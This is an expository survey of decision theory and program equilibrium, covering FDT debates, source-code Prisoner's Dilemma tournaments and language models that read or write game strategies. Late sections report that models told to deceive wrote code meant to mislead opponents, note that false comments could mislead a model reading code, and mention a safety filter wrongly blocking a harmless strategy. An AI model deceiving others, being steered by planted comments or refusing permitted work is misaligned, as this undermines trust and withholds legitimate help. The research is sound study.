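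A variant removes some of the suspicion. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or one that follows causal decision theory. The TDT player takes only the closed box and averages $500,000. The causal player takes both and averages $501,000. But whatever the other theory recommends, a theory's followers earn about half a million dollars more by taking only the closed box:

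| | Other theory takes only the closed box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Own theory takes only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Own theory takes both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

So the TDT player makes the best choice open to it and still does worse than the causal player. As one participant remarked, the causal player has made a mistake here but loses less by it.

Kosoy applied her proposal to the hardest case, in which the predictor simulates XDT, her name for whichever decision theory is correct. She expects XDT to take both boxes and get $1,000. A commenter objected that XDT's followers could get a million by taking only the closed box. Kosoy replied that he should consider the problem from the precursor's point of view. The precursor knows that XDT takes both boxes and can't change this, so the closed box is empty and a successor that took only that box would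 get nothing. The commenter thought this assumed the answer. The two meant different things by "correct". Kosoy meant the algorithm that a rational precursor should build.

Their disagreement is close to the original one about Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each row of the anti-Newcomb payoff table, but an XDT agent can only reach the cells where it and the simulation agree. Kosoy's answer depends on the precursor having no link to the simulation. She notes that if the predictor's simulation also runs the precursor, this becomes an ordinary Newcomb's problem and the agent should take only the closed box. An agent that goes by origin must therefore still be able to recognise copies, though of its precursor rather than of itself.

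### Cooperating with copies

Another commenter objected that agents use quining to cooperate with their copies in program games, and that agents that rely on their origin instead would lose this ability. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that if two successors have symmetric precursors, an assumption about what one precursor wrote also determines what the other wrote, so the successors cooperate. The timed version can even cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, because the program π it chooses may itself be a UDT agent. She counted this in favour of the timed version, since the other versions don't seem to share this advantage.

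She conceded one kind of case, in which the other copy exists by coincidence, with no logical connection to the precursor's decision. Her agents don't treat that copy as linked. She thinks they are right not to, and that a precursor who followed UDT would not build a UDT agent in that case either.

Dai connected this to an older problem. Suppose most agents are UDT agents and cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a random opponent. A human programmer adding one more agent does better to add a defector, which gets 3 against a cooperator instead of 2. Dai had in mind a human-built AI that meets an alien AI in space, where each side can arm itself or refrain. Under Kosoy's proposal, whether the human-built AI cooperates depends on how strongly it thinks its designers' reasoning is connected to the alien designers' reasoning. That seems reasonable, but it makes cooperation harder to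 establish, because the two programs can read each other's code but their programmers may be long dead or impossible to model.

### A successor that can simulate its precursor

Dai also worried that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could run the precursor and see exactly what it wrote. The successor would then know that the precursor did not write anything else. The expected payoff given a statement is an average over the cases where the statement is true, so it is undefined when there are no such cases. Proof-based agents have the same problem with their own choices.

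Kosoy tentatively proposed calculating the expected payoff with only as much computing power as the precursor had. The precursor can't simulate itself, so its output remains uncertain at that level. The successor could use its extra power to search the options more thoroughly and, in the timed version, to run the program it finds. She said she needed to think more about it. Another commenter thought her formulas did not resolve the central difficulty, because they still lacked a reasonable account of logical counterfactuals. Kosoy agreed that this problem remained and expected the solution to come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

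## Two agents that run almost the same procedure

A copy with renamed variables makes the same choice as the original, so an agent that meets one only has to recognise it. Many agents calculate a little differently from each other, so they usually make the same choice but sometimes don't. An agent can't prove that such a near-copy will always choose as it does, because that is false.

### Choosing the output of a function

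In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares present functional decision theory (FDT). One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who sits in another room and reasons in the same way. Neither can influence the other's move. The main theories differ in what they tell the agent to suppose when she considers a move:

| Theory | What the agent supposes | Her move |
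|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Her move changes, and so does whatever it causes | Defect |
| Evidential decision theory | She learns that she makes this move | Cooperate |
| Functional decision theory | Her decision procedure returns this move wherever anything carries it out | Cooperate |

An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function. The twin computes the same function, so if it returned "defect", both would defect and get 1. If it returned "cooperate", both would get 2. The value of an action a is

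U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) u(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states s of the world, and u(a, s) is the payoff for doing a in state s. P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what. The "do" term means that the agent sets the function's output to a, updates everything in the graph that depends on that output, and leaves the rest unchanged. Causal decision theory uses the same formula with the agent's physical action in place of the function's output.

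Levinstein and Soares call the link between the twins subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent if both result from the same function, even if neither causes the other. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the player's function even though the predictor makes the prediction before the player chooses.

Programs with different formatting, comments, variable names or languages can compute the same function, so FDT disregards formatting by definition. But a function only has to return the same output for the same input. If each player receives its own source code as an input, a comment in one player's code makes the inputs different, and the definition no longer guarantees matching moves.

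The agent also has to know that the other program computes her function. Levinstein and Soares assume that the graph already contains this information. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Levinstein and Soares also admit that FDT still needs an account of logical counterfactuals. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* is about this gap.

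Subjunctive dependence is meant to be narrower than correlation. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor bases its prediction only on the player's eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on what her decision function returns.

Levinstein and Soares use a blackmail letter to show why an agent should ignore some correlations. A homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is good evidence that she has no termites, so under evidential decision theory she should pay. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, so under functional decision theory she should keep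 the $1,000.

### When the twins calculate differently

Levinstein and Soares describe the twin as running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), Kollin objects to the words in brackets. Real agents can't carry out an ideal decision theory exactly. They estimate payoffs from samples and use rules of thumb for problems too hard to solve, and two agents are unlikely to take all the same shortcuts.

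Suppose two programs estimate expected payoffs from random samples, one with 1,000 samples and the other with 1,001. They make the same move in nearly every game, but differ in a few close cases. Changing `1000` to `1001` edits a single character, yet the two programs compute different functions.

In Kollin's graph, the ideal theory is one node, with an arrow to a separate node for each agent's approximation of it. Each approximation determines that agent's move. When the first agent supposes that its own approximation returns a different result, the second agent's node doesn't change. Each agent then gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

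An agent might hope that the other happens to use exactly the same approximation. Let q be the probability of that, and let c be the probability that the other cooperates if it uses a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 3, the agent expects:

- from cooperating: 2q + 2c(1 − q)
- from defecting: q + (1 + 2c)(1 − q)

The difference is 2q − 1, so the agent should cooperate if q is above one half. Kollin replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and that the slightest difference separates the nodes, so q will be far too small.

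### What conditional probabilities still register

Kollin would replace the "do" in the formula with an ordinary conditional probability. The agent then estimates how likely the other is to cooperate given that its own procedure returns "cooperate", and given that it returns "defect". Both approximations derive from the same ideal theory, so the output of one is evidence about the other's.

Suppose the two moves match with probability m, whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating is worth 2m on average, because the agent gets 2 if the other cooperates too and otherwise nothing. Defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m. Cooperating is better when m is above 3/4:

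| Chance that the moves match | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.02 |

If an edit makes one program differ from the other in one game out of a hundred, this agent still cooperates. An FDT agent that requires both programs to compute the same function defects, even though the two would almost always make the same move.

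The assumption that the chance of a match is the same for either move matters. If an opponent cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does, a cooperating agent also finds a match 90% of the time, but defecting earns 2.8 on average and cooperating earns 1.8. In general, the agent should cooperate only if doing so raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 50 percentage points.

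Kollin imagines that each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability, and that their errors are independent. Suppose this probability is 90% for both agents, and neither knows what the theory recommends, so each considers both answers equally likely. Their moves match if both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), a total of 82%, which is high enough for them to cooperate. If each follows the theory only 80% of the time, their moves match 68% of the time and they defect. They switch from defecting to cooperating when each follows the theory about 85% of the time.

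This cooperation depends on the agent not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. If it learned that the theory recommends cooperating, it could infer nothing further about the other agent from its own move, because their errors are independent. The other agent would cooperate 90% of the time either way, so the first would do better to defect. Kollin therefore requires that the agent know nothing that breaks the correlation in this way. He adds that weak reasoners might be highly correlated and still defect, because they fail to take the correlation into account.

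In Newcomb's problem, FDT's recommendation depends on what the predictor approximates. If she studies the player and bases her model on the player's own imperfect procedure, Kollin thinks FDT would recommend taking only the closed box. If she is merely a good psychologist, her prediction may not depend on the player's function in the required way, and FDT might recommend taking both boxes.

Conditional probabilities have drawbacks too. They don't make Kollin's agent pay the blackmailer if it chooses its rule before any letter arrives, because its willingness to pay is then no evidence about termites. But people usually think the conditional version gets the Troll Bridge problem wrong, because the agent refuses to cross a safe bridge. Kollin isn't sure what to conclude from that problem.

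### Could the agents share enough of the ideal theory?

The twins might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases, such as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. Kollin argues that they would then share a node only if they divided easy cases from hard ones in exactly the same way. He treats a theory as a huge table of recommendations, and two tables that cover different sets of situations are different statements, even if the sets differ by only one situation.

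This answer seems too strict, since the graph could have a separate node for each situation, and the agents would then share the node they need. Kollin replies that agents may not be able to describe every situation in full detail. His stronger point is that important real decisions are messy, so an agent will rarely be certain that it has computed the ideal answer. A commenter under the post objected to the rules about nodes altogether, arguing that people add such nodes to a model because they help predict what happens when an agent decides, and that different agents may reasonably draw them differently.

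The agents could also follow a shared convention about how to approximate. Kollin agrees that this might happen, but thinks it helps his side more. A rough convention makes the two moves more likely to match, which is all that an agent using conditional probabilities needs. To join the two nodes, the convention would have to fix every detail and require an agent with more computing power to calculate less accurately than it could, so that its answer came from the same function as a weaker agent's.

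A third suggestion is that each agent should pretend to be running the ideal theory, since the other's approximation derives from it. Kollin thinks this fails between two such agents. Each would expect the other to cooperate, because the other imagines a game between two ideal agents, and so each would defect.

Kollin compares FDT's position with an older way to rescue causal decision theory, which is to define "I" to include every exact physical copy of a person. A person who cooperates then makes all the copies cooperate, but painting one copy's room a slightly different colour would end the cooperation. FDT ignores the paint, just as it ignores comments. But if FDT requires both agents to compute the same function, it resembles a CliqueBot that compares behaviour instead of text, and a single difference in behaviour still ends the cooperation.

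### A calculator with reversed signs

It may be unclear whether two systems run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one. The foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not, so it displays −4 for 2 + 2.

If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in the foreign country write positive numbers with a minus sign, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks nothing about the two machines settles which description is right. Similarly, he argues that whether a predictor who simulates the player runs the player's algorithm depends on how one reads her computer's symbols, so FDT recommends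 one-boxing under one reading and two-boxing under another.

He also doubts that a general theory of computation would help. Many such theories count a physical process as running an algorithm if some mapping connects its states to the algorithm's steps, and one process usually fits many algorithms this way. Part of the US economy might happen to fit the player's algorithm. An FDT agent choosing boxes would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

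Several replies start from what the player needs to know. A commenter under MacAskill's post pointed out that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning their outputs correspond one to one. A player can think "one box" while her simulation thinks "une boîte", and it's still clear which outputs go together. Matching "one box" with "deux boîtes" would get the predictor's behaviour wrong. The player and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but the payoffs in Newcomb's problem don't depend on these.

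Another defender of FDT proposed that two systems are relevantly alike if knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. The calculators pass this test, whatever the minus sign means. The test is useful to an agent that is still deciding, because it doesn't know its own output yet, though it may seem useless for machines so simple that one can just press the buttons.

The defender applied the test to twins written in two programming languages, C and an invented language c that swaps the roles of capital and small letters. One twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. Suppose the first twin cooperates:

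1. Take the full record of the computation that led it to cooperate, and swap "red" and "blue" throughout. If the procedure treats the colours alike, the result is a valid record for a twin in the blue room.
2. Translating a program from C to c never changes its behaviour, so the twin written in c also cooperates in the blue room.

The same steps work for defection, so the first twin can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. This reasoning works well for harmless rewriting because the twin deduces the other's move rather than relying on a statistical pattern. It doesn't work for the programs with 1,000 and 1,001 samples, since no valid deduction leads from one output to the other in every game.

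### Sharing only the part that decides

Soares argues that the twins can differ in almost everything else. If two people each drew a picture to amuse a child, their personalities and memories would make the drawings differ. In a simple game with known payoffs, both might ignore all that and do the same short calculation. Cooperation requires only that they share this calculation. Similarly, a predictor may be unable to guess what someone will draw but still know that she will take one box.

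How much two people need to have in common depends on how they decide. Soares notes that someone still torn between theories draws on her personality and on arguments she heard recently, so more of her would have to match the other person. His point also answers part of Kollin's objection, since two agents with very different abilities may do identical arithmetic in a small game. But this helps only if both agents reduce the problem to the same small game, and Kollin doubts that they will in realistic cases.

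A commenter on Soares's argument suggested that agents could build the shared part deliberately. They would combine what each knows about the other into a single procedure and let it influence both their moves. Howard made a similar proposal, to compare only the subroutine that plays the game. Both proposals have the same weakness, because each agent must check that the other will follow the procedure.

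### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He argues that unless a predictor runs an exact simulation, there is no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would have returned if the player's had returned something else. His examples of similar but not identical pairs include two brothers and two successive versions of a language model.

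The obvious fix is for an agent to ask what it would expect if it learned that its algorithm returns a certain action. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this turns FDT into a form of evidential decision theory. If a predictor tests for a gene that makes people more likely to take both boxes, then learning that their algorithm takes one box would suggest to someone that they lack the gene and that the closed box is full. The revised theory would therefore recommend taking one box, even though the choice doesn't affect whether they have the gene.

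He thinks counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. In a standard example, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also harms their health, but smoking itself is harmless. If an algorithm checks for the lesion and then causes the harm, the agent's choice is correlated with an algorithm, so the agent again avoids smoking for no benefit. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity that doesn't rely on statistics, and he sees no plausible candidate.

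Demski had answered a similar charge in 2019, in comments on MacAskill's draft. He argued that causal decision theory also starts from a given graph of causes and doesn't explain how an agent obtains it. Logical dependence, he suggested, might be a subjective judgement, as probabilities are for many statisticians, rather than a fact the agent has to discover. He still considered the missing account a serious difficulty.

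That answer also bears on another of MacAskill's objections. He describes a series of cases that leads gradually from a simple physical cause to a full predictor, and argues that at some point a tiny change must switch FDT from taking two boxes to taking one. An editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied that good decisions often switch suddenly. Someone choosing the cheaper of two hotels will change her booking if a one-cent price rise makes the other hotel cheaper.

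When the traveler switches hotels, the two cost nearly the same, so the switch hardly matters. But if FDT requires the twins to run exactly the same function, their payoff drops from 2 to 1 as soon as the functions differ at all. The comparison with hotels works only if the dependence between the twins' choices comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether that dependence exists. For example, an agent that switches moves at q = 1/2 expects the same payoff from both moves at that point.

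The dispute makes little practical difference for harmless edits, because an agent can sometimes deduce one version's output from the other's without deciding what an algorithm is. An agent facing a near-copy can't avoid that question, and must either accept correlation as a reason to cooperate, as Kollin does, or find a principled way to say which correlations count. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* described the wider debate over FDT as an impasse between opposing intuitions.

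### Programs that see only how different they are

One can also ask which program the agent's author should submit, instead of how the agent should reason. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this question for programs that never see each other's text. Each program receives one number, which measures how different the two programs are, and returns a move. An independent mediator might supply the number.

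In their simplest example, each author chooses a threshold, and the program cooperates if the number is no higher than that. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus some noise. Each program gets its own noise, drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1. With the payoffs used so far, some pairs of thresholds give:

| Thresholds | Chance that each cooperates | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100%, 100% | 2, 2 |
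| 0.95 and 1 | 90%, 95% | 2, 1.85 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 25%, 50% | 1.75, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0%, 0% | 1, 1 |

Two thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium. If one author lowers hers slightly, her program defects more often, but the gap grows, so the other program defects more often too. With these payoffs, the two effects cancel exactly and she gains nothing. If the payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, lowering her threshold would leave her worse off.

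Any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 also form an equilibrium. So do any two thresholds of 0 or less, but then both programs always defect. Unequal thresholds don't form a cooperative equilibrium, but programs whose thresholds differ slightly still cooperate most of the time. Two CliqueBots that differ slightly would get only 1 each.

The kind of noise also matters. If the noise follows a bell curve, the programmers must choose equal thresholds no higher than the curve's peak. The programs then cooperate at most half the time, for an average of 1.5.

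Whether a comment matters now depends on the measure. Suppose it counts the characters by which the two texts differ and divides by 100, with the same noise as before and both thresholds at 1. A comment of five characters adds 0.05 to the number, so each program cooperates 95% of the time and gets 1.95. A comment of 100 characters ends the cooperation. If the measure instead compares what the programs do, neither comment has any effect.

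### What a single number can sustain

In their main theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an outcome of any two-player game is an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if each player gets at least as much as the other could limit that player to. Programs that read each other's full text can sustain the same outcomes.

The proof uses a very crude measure, which is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. The programs punish whenever it is 1. This is CliqueBot's test carried out by the mediator, so the theorem shows how little information cooperation requires. It does not show that cooperation survives small differences between programs. The measure can also rate two different programs as similar, which allows unequal agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time,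 for average payoffs of about 1.33 and 2.33 respectively.

A second theorem rules out such agreements under stricter conditions. The game and the measure must both treat the players alike, and each payoff must be a sum of separate contributions from the two moves, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. No program may look more similar to a given program than an exact copy does, and an author must always be able to make her program look as different as possible while it plays whatever she wants. Under these conditions, if an equilibrium gives the players unequal payoffs, another equilibrium is at least as good for both and better for one. The proof works because the player who gets less could submit a copy of the other's program.

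### Teaching neural networks to use the number

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They wanted a game that was easy to describe but too complex for a network to find its exact best reply, so each network had to produce a mathematical function instead of choosing between the two moves of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The closer the function was to one target, the more the network cooperated, and the closer it was to another, the more it defected. Each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected.

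The measure of difference was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on sampled inputs, plus noise. Because this measure compared behaviour, reformatting the code that ran the networks would not have changed it.

The two networks took turns training, each improving its own score against the other's current version. When they started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, with an average score of −5.257 over 26 runs. Defection is unsurprising here because a network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same.

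In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to score well against its own copy and against random networks. All of them learned to cooperate when the number was low and to move towards defection as it rose. The two networks in each pair then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was about −2.77. The two networks in a pair usually scored almost the same, with an average difference of about 0.04.

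The pairs cooperated almost fully after the separate training, then lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. The researchers also warn that random networks don't represent real opponents well. A network that has learned to tell its copies from random networks may still cooperate with a trained opponent that is too different from it, and that opponent can profit by defecting a little more.

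## Tournament programs and language models that read code

Most of the programs discussed so far exist only on paper, where one can assume that a proof search succeeds or that a simulation runs as intended. In 2013, the LessWrong user AlexMennen invited people to submit real programs that read each other's code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

### The 2013 tournament

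*Prisoners dilemma with visible source code* (2013) gives the rules. Each entry was a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. It received its opponent's code and had 10 seconds to return C or D. Every program played one round against every other program, with payoffs from 0 to 3 as before. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

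Each person could enter only one program. One participant pointed out that otherwise, whoever submitted the most copies of a CliqueBot would win. The participant also suggested that different people could begin their programs with the same 117 characters and cooperate with any program that began the same way. But the rules forbade entrants to copy each other's code, which ruled this out.

A sample entry in the announcement cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the program `(lambda (y) 'C)`, which always cooperates. The sample passes this program to its opponent as a Scheme list, not as text. Scheme drops comments and spacing when it reads code into a list, so no entry could react to its opponent's formatting. Entries could still react to names, strings and the order of instructions.

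According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), there were 21 entries, and the top three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. A participant later ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

| Entrant | What the program did | Score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defected half the time, at random | 38 | 32.03 |
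| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected half the time, at random | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent, but defected in every game | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Waited nine seconds and defected, except against unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three entrants | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | About 26.1 each |

Luck affected the original ranking, since three programs with the same behaviour scored 24, 26 and 28. In the reruns, the three random programs came third, sixth and seventh.

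Random programs did well for programs that learned nothing about their opponents. Many entries ran their opponent and based their own move on the result, but a random program can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Against an opponent that runs it once and copies the move, a program that cooperates half the time scores 1.5 on average. That is less than the 2 it would score by always cooperating, but more than the 1 that several of the more elaborate entries scored when they defected against each other.

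In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) takes the result as a sign that attempts to analyse code failed badly. The reruns only partly support this. Quinn's program did respond to its opponent's code, and it had the best average, but it cooperated only with the three programs that would have cooperated anyway. It waited nine seconds so that programs that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation with all 20 opponents would have earned 40 points, which no program reached even with luck.

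### Entries that reacted to small differences

selbram's program was meant to copy its opponent's simulated move, but only if the opponent could quine properly. Another entrant, HonoreDB, explained why this is a demanding test. The first copy that a quining program makes of itself often works like the original without matching its text, and only later copies are identical to each other. selbram had hoped to defect against programs that didn't simulate anyone and to cooperate with the rest. Instead the program defected against everyone.

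BloodyShrimp's program stored the length of its opponent's code and defected if the length changed in a later simulation. BloodyShrimp expected this check to catch programs that simulated with slightly altered copies of themselves, but it mostly caught simple entries, like the sample in the rules, that test their opponent on some short program instead of their own code. The check let the program defect against many opponents that cooperated, but it also led to some mutual defections.

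The program that came last, with 20 points, looked for particular words in its opponent's code. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", and it would also have cooperated with a plain defector whose code contained none of "quine", "eval" and "thread". Renaming one function in the opponent's code could therefore change the program's move. Another entrant had tried to make a program recognise itself, and invited future competitors to include the word "LightninRoy" in their code if they wanted its cooperation.

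nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used `eval`, Scheme's instruction for running code. The organiser ran the entries from an interactive prompt, where `eval` can use the prompt's definitions, but nshepperd's simulated `eval` didn't allow for this. The same text can behave differently in a different environment, so even an exact copy reliably predicts a program's behaviour only if the environments match.

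### Running an opponent without reading it

*Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* describes a contest in the programming language Haskell, in which programs could run their opponents under chosen conditions but couldn't read their source code. Each match lasted 100 rounds. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and this continued until one program was left or all the remaining programs tied.

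One participant noted that CliqueBots were impossible under these rules. No program saw another's text, so renaming a variable or adding a comment couldn't affect the result. Running time still mattered, though, because an entry called TwoFacedTit always cooperated if simulating its opponent took more than 10 milliseconds. Otherwise it copied the opponent's previous move and defected in the last round. Rewriting a program to run more slowly could therefore make TwoFacedTit cooperate with it in the last round.

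The time limits also caused problems. Before the deadline, a participant found that a program called TrollBot was defecting in games where its code seemed to require cooperation. TrollBot simulated a program that ran its own simulations, and the tournament's timer could fail when one time limit ran inside another.

Eleven programs competed, and the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs shared first place after cooperating with each other throughout the final. All three used simulations to work out whether an opponent would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would.

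In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs can sustain more cooperation when they learn more about each other. In the two tournaments, by contrast, programs cooperated more in 2014, when they couldn't read code, than in 2013, when they could. The 2014 programs also had 100 rounds in which to punish defectors, so the difference doesn't show that hiding the code helped. It suggests that the 2013 entrants could make little use of the extra information.

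### Language models as readers

Few people can write a program that works out what another program does, but a language model can attempt this directly because it has learned from large amounts of code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with the SPARC benchmark, whose 239 strategies come from Axelrod, a Python library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave the model each strategy's code and asked whether the program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the program to find the right answer.

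The models saw each program in its original form, without comments or meaningful class names, and with all its names replaced. Some models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 always reason before they answer. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Original | No comments or class names | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
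| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, direct | 68.5 | 66.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, step by step | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest lost little when the names disappeared, so they must have followed the logic of most programs. Qwen 2.5 Coder lost 19 points when it answered directly, falling to about the level of a coin toss, but only 7 when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning didn't make every model less dependent on names. GPT-4.1 Nano scored about 60% on both the original and the fully renamed programs when it answered directly, but when it reasoned step by step, it scored 82.2% on the originals and 68.9% on the renamed versions.

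Programs that use random numbers were harder to predict, which is partly unavoidable. A program that defects with 5% probability in each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten, so even a perfect reader can't be sure what it will do.

### Accuracy and consistency

A model can be about equally accurate on two versions of the same programs and still give different answers for many of them. o4-mini was wrong about 12.4% of the original programs and 12.0% of the same programs with comments and class names removed. Its answer could have changed for only 0.4% of the programs, if it made almost all the same mistakes both times, or for as many as 24.4%, if it made entirely different ones.

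SPARC also doesn't isolate the effect of comments, because it removes them together with the class names. A model that predicts a program correctly in both versions might still choose a different move against each. To test whether a comment changes a model's move, one could have the model play against the same program many times, with and without the comment. One would also have to measure how often the move changes when the text stays the same, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt.

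Comments pose a risk for language models that they don't pose for the programs in earlier sections. Python skips a comment that says "this program always cooperates", but a model processes it along with the code and may treat it as true. SPARC removes such hints and never adds false ones, so good results on it don't show that a model would ignore false comments.

### Programs that models write for each other

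Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each copy described a strategy in words and then wrote it in Python. After the programs had played, each copy saw its opponent's code and wrote a new program, for a total of ten programs per run.

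The researchers gave the models one of three goals: to maximise their own payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where it helped. Models with the third goal could mislead opponents through the logic of their code or through its presentation. According to GPT-4o, which judged the programs, these models tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead. However, they didn't score much better than their opponents.

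The researchers measured how much the programs themselves used their opponents' code by analysing each program's text without running it. They used its syntax tree to trace how the opponent's code passed through variables, function calls and conditions. The first programs used it most, and later ones used it far less. The models still adapted to their opponents. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But most of the reading now happened between games, when a model looked at the old code and wrote a new program.

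In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, as the models settled on variants of tit for tat and dropped the code that analysed their opponents. Tit for tat responds only to moves, so a comment in the opponent's code can't affect it during a game. The comment could still influence the model when it writes the next program.

### Models as approximate interpreters

A Python interpreter runs a program exactly, whereas a language model can read the program and estimate what it would do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this approximate interpretation. Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem only excludes methods that are right about every program, and a language model is sometimes wrong.

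Lin and colleagues use this ability to find good replies to other programs:

1. Hold the other players' programs fixed and give their code to the model.
2. Have the model write a program that does well against them.
3. Run the new program, recording its payoff and whether it passes tests for errors.
4. Turn the results into written feedback, and have the model revise its program.

The players take turns doing this. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a task called Level-Based Foraging, in which players on a grid have to work together to collect food.

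The third step is a useful safeguard. If a misleading comment leads the model to misjudge an opponent, its program should earn less than expected when it runs, and the model can then correct the program. But the game is a coordination game, so players gain by matching each other's choices, and no one is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It therefore doesn't test cooperation between rivals.

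Lin and colleagues hope that models will respond to what code means, and they describe formal verification as brittle to trivial changes in syntax. That criticism fits CliqueBot better than it fits proofs. Two DupocBots with large enough budgets still cooperate when a short comment is added to one of them, because each can prove that the other will cooperate, which a model can only estimate.

### Strategies in plain English

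Glass replaces the programs with short English documents. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Claude Opus 4.6 made these decisions in August 2026 for nine strategies, each of which played the dictator against all nine, including itself.

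The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if the recipient would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit that rule. A program that simulated its opponent would never finish, and DupocBot needs Löb's theorem to settle a similar case. Opus 4.6 chose sharing. In a related case, it cited tit for tat and Mirror's cooperative character, which Glass interprets as inferring the author's intent.

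This means the wording of a strategy can matter even when its rule stays the same. Mirror's document begins "I will treat you as you would treat me", which adds no instruction to the rule but may suggest a friendly intent. A colder statement of the same rule might lead a model to choose taking. Glass expects a model's reading to stay the same when a strategy is paraphrased, but the tournament used only one wording of each strategy.

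Two newer models read the same documents, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, while Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. This shows that different models mostly interpret the same text alike, but it doesn't show whether a model's interpretation would stay the same if the text were reworded. Fable 5's safety filters also mistook the document describing Chivalry, a harmless strategy, for a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight decisions, so Claude Opus 4.8 made those instead. In a real game, an unlucky choice of words could likewise keep a player's document from being read at all.

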